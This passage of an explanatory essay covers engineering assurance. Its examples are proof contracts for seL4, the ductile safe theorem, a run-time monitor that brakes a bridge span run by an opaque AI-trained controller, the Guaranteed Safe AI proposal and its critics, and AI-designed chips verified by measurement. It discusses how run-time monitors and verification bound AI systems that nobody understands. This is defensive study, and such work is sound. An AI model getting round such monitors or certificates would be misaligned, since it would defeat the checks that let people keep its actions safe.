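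Contracts also save less work when the parts depend closely on each other. Adding a simple, self-contained request to seL4 took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and proving it correct took about a person-year.

### Margins that allow a simpler calculation

A safety margin can make a design easier to analyze as well as stronger. Suppose a stiff beam carries 900 kN at its center and hangs from three equally spaced steel hangers, each able to carry 400 kN. The force in each hanger depends on tiny differences in their lengths, which nobody can predict before construction.

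The checker doesn't need to know the true forces. Mild steel is ductile, so an overloaded hanger stretches while still carrying its 400 kN, and the rest of the load passes to the other hangers. Structural engineers have proved that a ductile structure won't collapse if at least one set of internal forces balances the load without exceeding the strength of any part. This is called the safe theorem. Here the designer can submit 300 kN for each hanger, and the checker only has to confirm that these forces balance the load and that none exceeds 400 kN.

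This argument fails if the hangers are brittle. If the middle one were slightly short, it could reach 400 kN and snap, leaving 450 kN on each of the others, which would then snap too. The theorem also doesn't cover members that buckle. A client who wants to rely on it must therefore require ductile materials and thick members, and pay for a heavier bridge than a more exact analysis might permit.

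### A simple controller in reserve

With a run-time monitor, engineers can use a controller without analyzing it at all. Suppose an AI system has trained a controller to lower the lifting span of the bridge quickly, and nobody understands how it works. A monitor could check the span ten times a second and apply the brakes whenever the span is about to move too fast to stop in time. If the end of the span is h meters above its support and falling at v meters per second, and the brakes reduce its speed by at least a meters per second every second, the span can stop in time when

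v²/(2a) ≤ h.

The controller might speed up the span before the next check, so the monitor has to allow for the largest possible increase. Let a be 0.05, and suppose the motors can add at most 0.005 meters per second to the span's speed between checks. The table shows the monitor's decision when the span is 1 meter above its support.

| Speed now (m/s) | Lowest height at next check (m) | Longest stopping distance then (m) | Decision |
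|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.970 | 0.930 | Let the controller continue |
| 0.31 | 0.969 | 0.992 | Brake now |

If braking starts at 0.31 meters per second, the span stops about 4 cm above its support. The formula is an inductive invariant, so a short proof shows that the span never strikes its support, whatever the controller does. The proof assumes that the brakes and sensors work.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. An aircraft can't safely stop partway as a lifting span can, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it.

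A monitor can detect dangers that nobody predicted if they affect something it measures. A sensor for sideways movement would have detected the sway of the Millennium Bridge even if nobody knew the cause. But although a monitor can trigger the closure of a weak bridge to traffic, it can't stop the bridge from collapsing under its own weight.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

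In the lifting span example, the braking formula is the world model, the requirement that the span not strike its support is the specification, and the short proof is the certificate. For an AI system that designs whole bridges, the world model would have to cover steel, rivers, builders and crowds.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that demanding designs that are easy to check isn't feasible for the most serious dangers. In his view, the physical and social systems involved are too complex to model, and nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Engineers would also have to keep inspecting a physical machine to confirm that it still matched the model used in the proof. And they would lack a complete specification, since nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to people that covers every case.

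Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the proposal, answered such criticisms in early 2025. Defenders of the proposal say a model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for more possibilities than will occur and cover one application at a time. For example, the monitor's model needs only a lower limit on how well the brakes work, which can cover wet and worn brakes.

This is a good answer when engineers know what can go wrong. But they can make a model conservative only about the effects it includes, so it doesn't protect against a surprise like the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

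Results since then have been more encouraging for the verifier than for the world model. Dickson doubted that AI would improve formal verification enough to help in time, and the proofs of 2026 weaken that argument for software. But the proof for xv6 exposed a bug in the official model of the processor. Engineers design processors to match a written description, which nobody has for a river valley or a crowd.

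### Designs that work but nobody can explain

Requiring a checkable argument excludes designs like Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, whose advantages come from effects that nobody can yet analyze. Some recent AI designs look just as puzzling, but engineers have been able to check them.

Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues published one example at the end of 2024. They used a neural network to help design the metal structures that carry radio signals on wireless chips. The structures look random. In a January 2025 Princeton University announcement, Sengupta said that people can't really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He warned that human designers still have to correct some of the system's mistakes.

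The team accepted the designs after simulating them and measuring manufactured chips. This is a strong check because such a structure's response to several signals at once is the sum of its responses to each one. Engineers can measure how a signal at each frequency travels between each pair of connections. With four connections and 1,000 frequencies, this gives at most 16,000 numbers, from which they can calculate the response to any combination of those frequencies. Amplifiers' responses don't add up this way, so engineers also have to measure them at different power levels.

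The client doesn't need to know why a shape works if the design belongs to a class that is easy to measure. The physics of these structures is also well understood, even when a particular shape is not. But measurements on a few new chips don't show how the design will perform after years of use or how much later copies will vary.

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used software to design gravitational-wave detectors and published 50 of its designs in 2025. They could evaluate these designs only in simulation. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that the physicists needed months to understand one design, which sent light around an extra ring 3 km long. The design used a method of reducing noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier. This explanation gave the physicists a reason besides the simulation to expect the design to work.

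Manufacturers can test a chip before anyone relies on it, and discard it if it fails. A town can't do this with a bridge that is supposed to last 100 years. If the bridge's advantage comes from a new material whose aging nobody understands, a week of measurements can't replace the missing analysis. The town could first build a small footbridge from the material and monitor it, and use steel for the railway bridge in the meantime.
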